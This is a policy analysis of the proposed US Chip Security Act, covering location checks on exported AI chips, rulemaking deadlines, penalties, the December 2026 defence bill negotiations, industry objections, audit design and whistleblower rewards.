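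The rule has to take into account a "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before a failure becomes reportable, but the text doesn't specify how long, so the department could choose three days or three months. With a shorter window, BIS would catch more smugglers but would also have to investigate more chips that had merely broken, which would probably account for most lapses.

The June text also rules out reading the law as directing the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. It doesn't ban these features, but the department couldn't cite the law as a reason to demand them. The hardware clause also means the first location checks would have to rely on whatever key protection the chips already have.

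#### When the rules would take effect

The June text sets the deadlines below. The dates assume that the president signs the law on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with the mechanisms required | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
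| Any requirement for stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the study | End of 2030 |

The first version of the bill gave the department only 180 days to require location verification. The rules would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so they would not cover chips already installed abroad until those chips moved again.

The department could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that they burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis. This test is demanding, but the department itself would decide whether it was met.

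A violation would fall under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. For 2,400 chips at $30,000 each, the maximum would be $144 million. A penalty that grows with the size of the deal is a better deterrent than New York's fixed limits, at least for companies that can pay it.

#### A rule that would work

The June text gives the Commerce Department enough power to create a self-reporting safeguard if it wants one. A rule for the 100,000 exported chips might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

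> (a) Each chip must answer a location check every day. The signed reply goes to the exporter and BIS at the same time. (b) If a chip misses three checks in a row, or its replies are too slow to rule out that it is in a destination of concern, the exporter has three more days to find the cause or have the chip repaired. (c) After those three days, the exporter must report the chip to BIS. The chip must then pass a new check, or the owner must hand it over for examination.

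Paragraph (a) prevents an exporter from failing to report a lapse in order to protect a customer. Paragraph (c) deals with an owner who claims that a smuggled chip has stopped working. The rule would also need to exempt sites that stay offline for security, which could have surprise inspections instead.

The text would let the department keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. In the 2025 draft, only licence holders had to provide this information. But the June text does not require BIS to act on a report, and it sets no deadline for opening a case. The nuclear cases showed that a government can know exactly which safeguards it has lost and still have no effective response. Congress or the department would have to add rules for responding to reports.

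### The defence bill in December 2026

Supporters have tried to pass the chip measures as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga filed his June text as an amendment to the House version, though filing alone doesn't add it to the bill.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reports a vote of 219 to 206, while *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports 216 to 212. MeriTalk's summary of the bill's technology provisions includes a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department but not the Chip Security Act, so the vote is not good evidence that the House approved chip tracking.

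In the Senate, a package of changes by the defence bill's managers was to include the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to a 15 July news report reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The day before, Democrats had blocked debate on the bill over its cost and the war with Iran.

The chip measures were much closer to passing by December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott gave his approval on 3 December, the last that negotiators needed to attach all three measures to the defense bill. Scott had not signalled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill and the president sign it.

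The text has not been released, so nobody can be sure which wording on reporting has survived. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that pings are still optional. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, said at the hearing that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", but the June text would not guarantee this.

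A late change is also possible. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a related chip measure from that year's defence bill. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks accused the company of spending $5 million to fight his bill.

The other two measures cover some of what the Chip Security Act leaves out. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months, and also targets remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

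### Sponsors, chipmakers and Representative Foster

The sponsors argue that the United States can't safely export its best chips without knowing where they go. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast cites repeated cases of Chinese espionage and diversion, and Huizenga says the bill reflects industry feedback and would extend existing good practice. Under the 2025 draft, chips with security mechanisms might also qualify for larger shipments, faster approval and sales to more countries. Honest buyers in Southeast Asia might accept daily checks if they would otherwise wait months for a licence or get no chips at all.

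The smuggling cases support the sponsors' view that paper controls are inadequate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintains that the company complied with those controls, Mollman reports. The cases don't show that the bill would stop smuggling, since a smuggler who can extract the key, use an exempt site or rent chips remotely could still get around a location check.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that tracking is "potentially infeasible". That objection is partly out of date, because the June text calls for feasible techniques, requires a cost analysis and avoids requiring hardware changes. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster told an interviewer that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the tracking requirement with "yeah, of course we can do this". This is only Foster's account, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

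Nvidia's own software is stronger evidence. In December 2025, the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that, according to EconoTimes, uses server data and communication delays to estimate where chips are. At its present scale, it shows that chips can be located in cooperative data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a claim that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. This requirement would give Nvidia some power over customers who want to leave the programme.

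The association's word "untested" is harder to dismiss. Customers who volunteer to run tracking software have no reason to attack it, so two or even ten years of smooth operation would reveal little about how well it resists smugglers. Before making pings compulsory, the Commerce Department should pay a team to try to move a server to another country while making it appear not to have moved.

Fleet Intelligence may also not send anything to the government automatically. When NVIDIA announced that some foreign customers must use it, the company described it as letting customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". This suggests that customers produce a record when an auditor asks for it. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites itself.

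### The problem with periodic inspections

If the Commerce Department chose audits instead of pings, the law would probably be much less effective. Rehman argues that the bill's "periodic" inspections should be random or at very short notice, so that the owner can't move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors have long used surprise visits for the same reason.

If auditors visit each data centre on the same two dates every year, an owner could ship the chips out the day after one visit and bring them back before the next, almost six months later. All 100,000 chips together could do the computing needed to train a frontier model in about 29 days, so the owner would have time for six such training runs. If the two visits were on random dates, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one fell during a 29-day absence. Daily pings, with a rule that flags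 three missed pings, would reveal the absence in three days.

Inspections are still useful alongside pings. An inspector can look for a computer answering pings on behalf of missing chips, check who is renting the servers, and visit sites without an internet connection. The June text allows combinations of mechanisms, so the department could require daily pings and send its few officers to the sites with the most suspicious lapses.

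Rehman also thinks the bill's deadlines are too long. They are upper limits, so the department could require pings within months. But it would probably need the full time to build a system for receiving the results. If it required pings before anyone was ready to act on them, owners would learn to ignore the requirement.

### China's complaint about back doors

A back door is a hidden way into a computer for someone other than its owner. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches, and that adding them would help hackers and hostile governments. Chow reports that Beijing has since criticized the Chip Security Act for other reasons,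 including the harm it could do to global supply chains.

China has an interest in keeping smuggled chips hard to trace, but the objection also has technical merit. Any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys officials could obtain with legal authority. A researcher soon found a way to use its encryption while defeating the government's access, and few people bought the chip. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip when it argued against compulsory access to its own chips.

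A location check needs much less access than a kill switch. The chip only has to sign a random number and send it back. It doesn't have to accept commands, reveal customers' data or stop working. But an owner can't easily tell whether the software does anything else. Chipmakers could publish the code, let outside researchers examine it, and use attestation to show that the chip is running the published version. Foreign owners would still have to trust the hardware.

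Location records are also sensitive, for the same reasons as notices sent to a foreign government. The June text requires the Commerce Department to clarify how the rules would work in countries with strict laws on privacy or on keeping data within their borders. A local auditor could hold the detailed records.

Foster told the same interviewer that he plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and the system would verify that licence before a chip could connect. The clause on kill switches in the June text wouldn't stop a later Congress from requiring one. A buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf could therefore reasonably see location checks as a first step towards stricter controls, even if the checks are harmless, and might prefer Chinese chips without them. The waiver is partly a response to this risk of losing customers. A narrower commitment would probably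 reassure buyers more, such as a published protocol that can return a location signature but can't receive any other instruction.

### Paying people to report smuggling

People can also report violations that a chip cannot. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report violations of chip export controls 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. If a tip led to the $144 million penalty in the earlier example, the reward would be between $14.4 million and $43.2 million. The bill would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

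A warehouse worker might see someone changing labels, and a bookkeeper might notice that a Malaysian customer's bills all go to a company in Beijing. Neither event would trigger a location check. Rewards also require no hardware changes and apply to chips already abroad, so they are useful while the Commerce Department writes its rules.

They work only if someone knows about the violation, comes forward and is believed. The reward also depends on the government collecting a fine, so an employee of a shell company with no money might get nothing. Paying a modest fixed amount for any tip that led to the recovery of smuggled chips would help in those cases. BIS could also compare tips with location records, because a report that a server had left Johor would be far more convincing if the server's chips had stopped responding the same week.
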